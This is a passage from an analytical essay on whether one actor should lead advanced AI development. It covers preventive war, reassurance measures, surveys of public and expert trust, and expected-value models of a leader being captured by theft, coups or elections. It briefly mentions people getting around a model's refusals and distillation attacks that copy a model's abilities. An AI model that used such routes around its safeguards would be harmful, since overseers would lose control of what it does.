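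Truman's restraint is some evidence that a democracy can hold a temporary monopoly without using it against its main rival. But the monopoly gave him less power than it might seem. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A leader whose AI could disarm its rivals easily would face a much stronger temptation than Truman did.

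### Do democracies avoid preventive war?

Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that only non-democratic states wage preventive wars against rising rivals. In his account, declining democracies try to accommodate a rising democracy and build defensive alliances against a rising non-democracy. Voters and legislators make it harder for a democracy to start a destructive war over a threat that may never arise.

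Jack Levy disputed this in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), arguing that democratic leaders do consider preventive force and can win public support for it. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from building a bomb. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

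Schweller's theory concerns shifts of power between major states, so these examples do not refute it. Osirak was a single raid, and the invasion of Iraq had several motives. But in all three cases, democracies used force against a weaker country that had no nuclear weapons and that they expected to defeat. This suggests that democracies avoid attacking strong rivals in good part because they expect heavy losses. A long AI lead might reduce those losses, or a president might at least believe that it would.

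The attack on Osirak may also have made the problem worse, because Iraq moved to a larger, secret weapons programme afterwards. An attack on an AI project could similarly lead a government to hide its next one.

If Schweller is right, a democratic leader faces the greater danger of preventive war when its main rival is authoritarian, because the state that is falling behind decides whether to attack. If the United States led, China would make that decision, and American democracy would not by itself make China any less likely to attack. If China led, the United States would decide how to respond. Schweller would expect it to form alliances, but the CNAS report raises the possibility of strikes.

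### Which leader could make a believable promise?

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a leader's present behaviour is weak evidence of how it will use a decisive advantage. The leader will be far more powerful by then, so penalties that deter it now may no longer matter. Its aims may also change, because different people come to power or because dominance changes those already in charge. A rival will therefore consider not only the leader's stated intentions but also whether it can inspect the leader's work, whether a promise would survive a change of government, and whether the leader has kept earlier promises.

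**A private company** could admit inspectors and publish the rules its models follow, but its promises can't bind its home government. Rivals would probably regard it as an arm of that government. A study quoted by Patell and Guest found that after DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also note that the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Some Americans view Chinese companies the same way. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent work under significant government oversight.

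The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might persuade foreign officials that the company has aims of its own. It also showed them how hard Washington can press a company that refuses its demands. A good reputation would therefore give a safety-focused company little protection from rival states unless its government also made credible promises.

**A democratic government** can sign treaties, and its courts, journalists and opposition parties make violations harder to hide. But voters replace their leaders, and a new leader may reject an earlier deal. A rival government deciding whether to give up its own AI programme would remember two cases. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels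 overthrow him.

Domestic accountability may also do little to protect foreigners. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Presidents have repeatedly used force without congressional approval, including in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A 2014 bill would have required more consultation, but only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted over a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled strike, which could take hours and involve no soldiers.

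In **an international body**, more governments could object if one member wanted to break a promise. Forethought points out that such a body also leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. Belfield thinks an allied project could be less adversarial than a national one, and Mueller suggests that even a group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American aims. That depends on the allies having real power, because China would have little reason to trust a body in which the United States could overrule everyone else.

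An authoritarian state may keep the same ruler for decades, so its promises need not expire after an election. But courts and voters can't hold the ruler to them, and foreigners are less likely to discover a violation. In 2015, Xi Jinping said China did not intend to militarise its artificial islands in the Spratlys, but China later put missiles on them. China has said since 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. It has kept that promise, though it has never fought a war in which breaking it seemed necessary. Rivals would probably demand more inspection from an authoritarian leader than from a democratic one.

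### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

Reassurance measures can improve what a rival receives under a deal, reduce its losses if the leader breaks the deal or make a broken promise less likely. Returning to the original example, in which acting is worth 0.25:

| Offer | Rival's payoff if the leader keeps its promise | Rival's payoff if it doesn't | Trust the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | 0.30 | 0.05 | 80% |
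| Larger share of the benefits | 0.45 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Access to the models | 0.30 | 0.15 | 67% |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |

The leader would still do better under the last deal than by fighting, since it would keep 0.55 of the stake instead of 0.45.

**Shared benefits** are the easiest offer to make. A leader could sell cheap access to medicines and other AI inventions, or give non-members a share of its profits, as Forethought proposes for an international project. But the leader could stop sharing at any time. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they last as long as both sides behave well.

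The leader could also hand over something it would lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of its AI chips in another country, where the leader could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. In the basic deal, the leader gains 0.25 by breaking its promise, so the chips would have to be worth more than that. If AI then made the stake ten times larger, a deposit that was worth about 0.25 of the old stake would be worth only about 0.025 of the new one. The leader would have to keep adding chips, and it might be powerful enough to take them back by force.

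**Sovereignty guarantees** are promises not to overthrow other governments or seize their territory. A leader could write these promises into its models' specifications so that the models would refuse to help break them. It could also adopt a policy against striking first. Patell and Guest consider the specification a useful signal but not a guarantee, because people often get around a model's refusals and its owner can retrain it. Even a model that always refused to help with an attack might invent technology that another system could use to carry one out.

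**Verification** would help most but is among the hardest measures to arrange. A rival would need to know that the leader's declared systems could not or would not attack it, and that the leader had no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might require inspectors to track large numbers of chips across the leader's territory. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so widely used that effective inspection would expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on visible markers for military AI. These markers could reduce some suspicion, but a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to leave them off.

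**Access to the models** is the only one of these measures that protects a rival after the leader breaks its promises. Access over the internet wouldn't provide much protection, because the leader could end it at once. Giving a rival the model weights would be much harder to reverse, but the rival could then remove the model's safeguards and use it to catch up, and the leader would lose some of the time it wanted for safety work. As a compromise, the leader could share systems for defence against cyberattack and hold back those most useful for AI research or weapons, although many models could be used for both defence and these other purposes.

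Some forms of reassurance also conflict with protection. A leader that leaves its data centres vulnerable gives rivals a way to punish a broken promise, but makes a preventive attack easier. Mueller thinks governments can combine some measures without this conflict. Protecting AI infrastructure, for example, gives a country little additional power to attack others.

Whether China believed an American offer would also depend on when it was made. Aschenbrenner's offer would come when the United States was already certain to win and needed nothing in return, which is when its promise would be hardest to believe. The United States could make a more credible offer while China could still refuse it, and begin inspections and deposits before either country had decisive AI.

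## Whom do the public and experts trust to control advanced AI?

A leader needs cooperation at home as well as from its rivals. Voters can remove a government they don't trust with AI, and engineers can refuse to work for it. Surveys give some idea of whom people would accept, but they measure different kinds of trust. A regulator writes rules for systems that others run. An operator runs the systems under someone else's oversight, and an actor with sole control runs them without any. Someone might trust the US government to regulate AI companies but not to operate a superintelligence, especially without any outside check.

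Most surveys are about regulating AI, but the single-leader argument is about one actor operating it, and having sole control if its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.

### Who should run the most capable systems?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, come closest to asking Americans this question. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

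The most common answer was "none of the above." Among people who chose a type of institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat an answer of "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people considered the options and trusted none of them. We can't tell which they meant because the question had no separate "don't know" answer.

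The preference for partnerships is surprising because most of the same people wanted the United States to lead. Seventy-two percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Perhaps they want American developers to be ahead but don't want one American institution to control the result. The question also didn't specify who would belong to a multinational partnership, so some people may have pictured a group of allies led by the United States.

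Sargent and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to people's choices, holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. The table shows their results, converted to the change in the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above" for each extra point out of 10 on an attitude.

| One more point on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
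|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | No clear effect | −9% | +12% |
| Importance of US leadership | +18% | +28% | +19% | +26% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | No clear effect | No clear effect | +11% | +14% |

People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each of these options, mainly because they were less likely to answer "none of the above". Concern about China and valuing monitoring were linked to opposite preferences between the US government and a multinational partnership. If two people differ only in their concern about China, which one rates at 5 and the other at 10, the estimates imply that the more worried person has about 2.5 times the odds of preferring the US government. The same difference in how much they value monitoring raises the odds of preferring the multinational partnership by about 60 percent.

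These are correlations, but they suggest that a crisis with China could increase support for a national project. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which uses the same survey, reports that people who knew more about AI valued American leadership more but were no more worried about China. Worry about China therefore seems to come from the wider rivalry rather than from knowledge of how China would handle AI.

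People in households earning at least $100,000 also had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" as those in households earning under $25,000.

### Which governments do people trust to regulate AI?

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the U.S. and China to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results for people's own countries, and Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the rest.

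| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These medians are figures for the middle country, not the world's population, and countries differed widely. In India, 89 percent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22 percent in Greece.

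Overall, people trusted the United States more than China with AI. But according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), more people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina, Turkey and Mexico. In Mexico, 38 percent trusted China and 24 percent trusted the United States. In Nigeria, 79 percent trusted each country. Pew did not survey people in China, so the results don't show how much Chinese citizens trust their own government with AI.

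People in allied countries were often doubtful too. Pew surveyed seven of the eight allies that would join the United States in founding Forethought's proposed AGI project, all except New Zealand. South Korea was the only one where a majority trusted the United States to regulate AI, and in Australia 30 percent did. Majorities in six of the seven trusted the European Union. People may trust the EU more because it regulates AI without competing for the lead, so it might lose that trust if it ran its own AGI project. Still, allied governments could struggle to persuade their voters to support joining a project that Washington controlled.

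### Do 44 or 31 percent of Americans trust their own government?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, cites two surveys of Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI. Pew found that 44 percent trusted it, while the polling company Ipsos (2025) found that 31 percent did, the lowest share of any country in its survey. A change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, since Pew questioned Americans in March 2025 and Ipsos ran its survey from March 21 to April 4.

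| | Pew | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people judged | "The United States" | The US government |
| What it would do | Regulate AI "effectively" | Regulate AI "responsibly" |
| What counts as trust | "A lot of trust" or "some trust" | Agreeing with the statement "I trust the government" |
| Who answered | A national sample of adults | Adults under 75, online |
| Trust | 44% | 31% |
| Distrust | 47% | 58% |

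Pew's wording makes it easier to express trust than the Ipsos statement does. "The United States" could include courts, states and independent experts, while "the government" may make people think of the current administration. Someone with a little trust can also choose "some" in Pew's survey but might not agree with the Ipsos statement. Only 8 percent of Americans told Pew they had a lot of trust.

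Other countries show similar gaps. In Canada, 64 percent trusted their country in Pew's survey and 40 percent trusted their government in the Ipsos one. The figures for Germany were 70 and 49 percent. But in Mexico the Ipsos figure was higher, at 67 percent against Pew's 50, so wording can't explain all the differences. Online surveys may overrepresent younger, urban and educated people in some countries.

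Whether Americans are the least trusting also depends on the survey. In Pew's results, people in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan trusted their own countries less than Americans trusted theirs. In both surveys, more Americans distrusted their government on AI than trusted it, but neither survey covered whether the government should run AI itself.

Much of this trust seems to depend on who is in office. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. If the presidency changed parties during a national AI project, the project might gain one party's trust and lose the other's.

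### Companies, parties and scientists

A safety-focused company would start with little public trust if Americans judged it by its industry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. The poll asked about these leaders as a group, so Americans might have more trust in a company with a better safety record.

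The federal government may not be a better alternative to AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly, subtracting distrust from trust. AI companies scored −14, and the federal government scored lower. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores.

Neither political party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Thirty-nine percent thought neither party could do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

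Scientists did better in a survey of 2,000 US adults that the consultancy Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that people's first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and then the companies that build it. But people who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five people trusted nobody, which makes it more plausible that some of the "none of the above" answers in Sargent and colleagues' survey expressed real distrust.

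Americans would probably support a leader that slowed down, including a president who used a long lead to work on safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development. The current president, however, wants to move fast.

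Americans support slowing AI development, but they also want their country to lead. Gallup found that 79 percent thought it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 80 percent considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. When Americans rate a lead alongside other goals, safety seems to matter to more of them.

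Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The first group must include people who fear criminals and terrorists as well as people who fear governments and companies. Even so, a single leader that promised only to prevent humans from losing control of AI would not address many people's main worry.

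### Would people accept one actor with sole control?

In two small experiments, one researcher asked people in the United States directly about sole control of superintelligent AI. The participants, 39 in the first experiment and 40 in the second, included both liberals and conservatives. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. They agreed strongly that no single country should have sole control, with averages above 6, and their average trust in any single actor with such control was only about 2. They also preferred a joint international project to a competitive race, with averages between 5.6 and 6.1.

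The first experiment tested whether people would become more supportive of international cooperation after thinking through whom they would trust with sole control of advanced AI. Most participants who did the exercise concluded that they would trust nobody, but their support for cooperation did not change significantly. Support was already high, so it had little room to rise. The experiment was also too small to find a modest effect. With about 20 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a short exercise.

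The second experiment put people in the position of a US president after an AI breakthrough and asked whether they would order a preventive military strike on China. Ninety percent of conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals. But the two groups did not differ significantly in support for international cooperation.

If this result held in a larger sample, it would suggest that people can support cooperation in general and still choose force in a crisis. But each political group had at most about 20 members, and perhaps half that if some participants never saw the scenario. Even with 20 conservatives, a result of 90 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 68 to 99 percent. Responses to an imagined crisis are also a poor guide to what a president would do with military advisers and a nuclear-armed opponent.

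A reader of the results pointed out another weakness in the answers about sole control. Most people would probably agree that no country should have sole control of almost anything. Their answers might change if the alternative were a dangerous race, which is the comparison supporters of a single leader want them to make.

### What do researchers and foreign policy experts think?

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and a leader needs to employ many of them. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked how much the researchers would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

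Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, while Facebook and the Chinese companies scored poorly. The most trusted organisations had little part in developing AI, as Zhang and colleagues note, so they had had few chances to disappoint people.

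Researchers and the public disagreed most about the armed forces. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military a trust score of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. The questions were not identical, because the public survey asked separately about developing AI and managing it. GovAI (2019), which published that survey, reported that Americans trusted the military and universities most to build AI. They trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

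A military project that most voters accepted could still have trouble keeping its scientists. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. But only 17 percent of the people contacted took part, and they answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI had only just begun to move away from being a nonprofit. Researchers might rate the same organisations very differently today.

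Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, summarise a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which asked foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035, not whom they trusted. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Almost 70 percent thought AI laboratories would be the most powerful non-state actors, and one of the experts' main concerns was that these companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

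The experts were also divided on how many actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only a few, while 54 percent expected dozens. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for better governance. If they are right, the public's current views may matter less than its views after an accident.

### Does trust make a leader trustworthy?

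Surveys measure how much people trust a leader, but the single-leader argument depends mainly on whether the leader is trustworthy, meaning that it would in fact run AI carefully and use it well.

Trust still has practical effects. Sargent and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people are more willing to accept a new technology and obey the rules for it if they trust the institutions in charge. A trusted leader can ask for patience during a long pause, and fewer of its staff will leave. But polls are an imperfect guide to what people will do. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores after its release in January 2025, although most Americans say they would be concerned if China led in AI.

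People's answers are also weak evidence of a leader's competence. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view, though both groups were judging the same laws and officials. Pew found similar gaps between supporters and opponents of governing parties, and between people excited about AI and people worried about it. Experts' trust also varied with their background. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in China trusted Chinese technology companies more than those who had studied in the United States did.

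None of these people could inspect a leading project's internal safety tests. Their trust would be better evidence if they could read reports from independent inspectors, though few would have the expertise to judge those reports.

How much competence is it worth giving up for a more popular leader? Suppose a trusted leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more competent but distrusted one has a 10 percent chance. If the distrusted leader loses its staff or its legal authority, a careless rival with a 30 percent chance takes over. If that happens 15 percent of the time, choosing the distrusted leader carries a risk of

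0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 30% = 13%.

The distrusted leader remains the safer choice unless it is more likely than not to be pushed aside. But it might try to stay in place by hiding its work from the people who distrust it, which would make it harder for them to notice if it stopped being careful.

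## Does the argument survive if the wrong actor leads?

Anyone who supports a single leader is betting on who that leader will be. Chip controls or a national project begin years before anyone has decisive AI, so a different president, owner or country may hold the lead by the time it matters most.

### The break-even probability

Let G be the value of the future if the intended actor leads, B its value if a bad actor leads, and M its value if several actors stay close together. If the intended actor leads with probability p, backing a single leader is worth pG + (1 − p)B. That is more than M if

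p > (M − B) / (G − B).

Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best possible future scores 1. If a good leader scores 0.8, a bad one 0.2 and several actors 0.6, a single leader has the higher expected score only when the probability of a good one is above 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. On these numbers, someone who thinks a good and a bad leader are equally likely should prefer several actors, even though a good leader would be the best of the three outcomes.

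The intended actor must keep the lead as well as win it, because a wrong actor may capture it later. If the intended actor has an 80 percent chance of taking the lead and a 15 percent risk of then losing it to capture, it has a 68 percent chance of holding the lead when it matters, which is just enough to justify the bet. With a 20 percent risk of capture, that chance falls to 64 percent, which is too low. The highest acceptable capture risk is about 17 percent.

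The next table shows the break-even probability if one value moves by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

| Value that changes | 0.1 lower | 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Several actors (0.6) | 50% | 83% |
| Good leader (0.8) | 80% | 57% |
| Bad leader (0.2) | 71% | 60% |

The case for a single leader depends most on how well things would go with several actors, though debates about American and Chinese leadership are mostly about how good or bad each leader would be. Someone who expects a close race to end in disaster might score the outcome with several actors at 0.3, and would then need only a 17 percent chance of the right leader to favor a single one. If they scored it at 0.7, they would need an 83 percent chance.

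A given change in the value of a bad leader affects the break-even probability less, but that value has the widest plausible range. If a cruel ruler could make the future as bad as −1, the break-even probability rises to 89 percent.

### How a lead changes hands

A lead can pass to the wrong actor in at least six ways, and efforts to widen it affect most of them.

| Route | Does widening the lead make it more likely? | Reason |
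|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Probably, unless security improves as fast | The models are more worth stealing |
| Seizure by the home state | Yes | Officials have more to gain, and more to fear from waiting |
| An election | Slightly | A longer lead spans more elections |
| New owners or managers | Probably | Control of the company is a bigger prize |
| A coup | Yes | Fewer outsiders have AI good enough to resist |
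| Rivals provoked into racing | Yes, if they have the means to speed up | They fear what the leader will do |

Six independent routes with a 3 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 17 percent, which would use up the whole margin in the example.

Theft is most dangerous when the leader behaves well and pauses for safety, because a rival that has stolen its model can keep going and take the lead, provided it has the skill and the chips to use the model. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that companies could reach the top two of the five security levels with quick fixes over a few months, so a leader has to start improving its security before it is ready to pause.

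Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. It reports that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation significantly shortens development. The agencies serve the US government, which would rather credit China's progress to copying than to skill, and it is hard to tell how much of that progress distillation explains. But if they are even partly right, selling access to a model gives away some of the lead. A leader could avoid this by keeping its best models to itself, but that would give a few insiders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

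A state can take control of a company gradually. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). The article links the idea to unease about AI among his voters, so a government may seek partial ownership for reasons unrelated to safety. A stake is much milder than seizure, and ordinary shares in Anthropic would not let the government outvote the founders, but it would still gain a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to restrain.

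Management can change even faster. AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that Nvidia had reinstated him by November 30. Nvidia makes chips rather than leading AI models, but a plan that depends on one company's management has to allow for sudden changes like this.

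Elections differ from the other routes because they can also remove a wrong actor. If each presidential election has a 10 percent chance of bringing one to power, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of three elections will. Voters can normally correct the mistake four years later, unless the winner uses AI to escape the next election. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that wins an AI race may not stay stable internally, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects to Aschenbrenner's plan partly because an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

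### Does widening a lead provoke rivals?

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple game between two countries to examine whether racing is in a country's own interest. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It then lowers the value of racing together, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The revised payoffs to one country are:

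| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in this table racing never scores worse than holding back. The two score the same if the rival holds back, and racing scores one point more if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on the paper's other claim, that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

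Let a be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and b the chance that it races if the country holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2a and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so restraint is better if

b < 2a / 3.

If racing would make the rival 90 percent likely to race, restraint is better as long as it would leave the rival less than 60 percent likely to race. The 60 percent is only an illustration, because it depends on exact payoffs that carry little weight in the paper. Evidence that China is somewhat likely to race anyway does not settle whether restraint is better, so the two sides need to argue about how much American behaviour changes that likelihood.

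*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, since neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The alleged distillation campaigns show Chinese companies trying hard to catch up, not a state crash programme. American pressure could still provoke such a programme. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

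### Which policies hold up?

A policy is a safer bet if it helps under the intended leader and does little harm, or some good, under the wrong one.

| Policy | If the right actor leads | If the wrong actor leads | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | More time for safety work | A bad American leader gets more time too | Fairly well |
| National project | The government can pause all development | One president controls the best AI | Badly |
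| Backing one company | A careful developer gets more resources | Supporters can't take back what they gave | Badly |
| Security for model weights | Rivals can't steal the lead | Thieves still get nothing, but the leader is harder to stop | Well |
| Transparency rules | Outsiders catch honest mistakes | Outsiders get an early warning | Well |
| Limits on what models will do | Rogue staff can't misuse them | The leader has to retrain them first | Fairly well |
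| Shared access | The leader loses some of its lead | Others have the means to resist | Well |
| Time-limited authority | The leader has to justify an extension | Its authority ends, if others can enforce the deadline | Well early, badly late |

Chip controls have the advantage of not favouring one American developer over another, so they don't depend on any one company staying careful. The United States is tightening them with a new rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Congress may soon bar Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that the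 ban was set to be added to the annual defence bill.

The controls also have loopholes and side effects. AsiaOne reports that Chinese AI companies are trying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington stops them, and one of the bills before Congress would let the government stop them. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who argue that the pressure could speed up China's shift to its own chips. They have a reason to say so, but the prediction is plausible over several years. If the wrong actor came to lead in Washington, Congress could let an 18-month ban expire, but it could not undo the growth of a Chinese chip industry in the meantime.

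A national project risks much more on one government. A week after rejecting calls for a slowdown, Trump promised to create an "AI Force" and wrote that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, as Ma reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (2026). A project under that policy would probably have used its lead to go even faster. The next president might be more cautious, but whoever designs the project can't know that.

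Forethought weighs this bet in detail in its analysis of merging Western projects, and suggests a way to reduce the stakes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. A national project limited in this way would be better, but only while someone could enforce the limits.

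Backing one company has the same weakness, with fewer public checks. If control of the company changes after it has trained a decisive model, withdrawing subsidies or contracts won't take the model away.

Forethought recommends better security, along with ways to prevent secret loyalties in AI, whether the West has one project or several. Security seems worth pursuing because hardly anyone wants an unknown thief to have the leader's models. However, Forethought expects a merger to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which is highly skilled and would try harder. Securing weights also doesn't prevent distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers could harm innocent customers, who would not know why their answers were worse.

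The best evidence that transparency works is METR's access to Anthropic, which led to a public correction of the company's account of its own acceleration. The correction would have been useful whether the company had made an honest mistake or wanted to hide something. Nobody has tested transparency on a leader secure enough to refuse inspectors. Limits on models face a similar problem, since a leader that controls training can remove those limits. Both measures help most before the leader becomes dominant.

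Sharing access does more to prevent domination. Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals would be at most about a year behind. The leader could still pause for several months, but its lead could not keep growing. But a careless buyer would have a model only a year behind the frontier, and distillers would have more to copy.

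Time limits have worked when other parties were strong enough to insist on them. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat as promised, while El Salvador's ruling party abolished presidential term limits once it controlled the legislature and the court. A leader's authority should therefore expire before the leader is likely to have AI that means it no longer needs anyone else's consent.

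The policies that hold up best if a different actor leads mostly do little to lengthen the lead, and one of them, shared access, shortens it. Security is the main exception. A government unsure who will lead should put security first, because it protects the time available for safety work without determining who controls the result.

### Three ways to decide

With an 80 percent chance of the right leader and a 15 percent risk of capture, backing a leader is worth 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. Keeping several actors is worth 0.6. Backing a leader has the higher expected value, but the difference of 0.008 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

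A more cautious person might choose the option with the better worst case. Comparing the 0.6 for several actors with a bad leader's 0.2 doesn't identify that option, because the 0.6 is an average. It could combine a 75 percent chance of a future worth 0.8 with a 25 percent chance that a reckless developer causes extinction. A single leader could also lose control of its AI and cause extinction, so both options have the same worst case unless a tyrant could make the future worse than extinction. If a tyrant could, the rule favours several actors, even if such a tyrant has only one chance in a thousand of leading. Few people would reject a policy with large benefits over so small a chance, so the rule works better as a warning about permanent tyranny than as a way to choose.

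The third approach is to keep options open. Suppose governments keep several actors for now and find out, in time to act on it, whether the intended actor would lead well and keep the lead. They back it in the 68 percent of cases where it would do both, and keep several actors otherwise. This is worth 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.736, much more than committing now.

Real governments would learn less than this, and they might wait too long. Some supporters of a single leader fear that China will catch up with the United States, which is ahead now. In the example, waiting is still better unless there is more than about a 24 percent chance that a bad actor takes a decisive lead in the meantime. If the only downside of waiting is that several actors stay close together, waiting is better even when the opportunity to back a leader will very probably disappear.

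Another advantage of this approach is that merging projects is easier than separating them. A government can combine several companies' work in an emergency, but once one project has a decisive advantage, nobody else may be able to break it up.

### If someone will lead regardless

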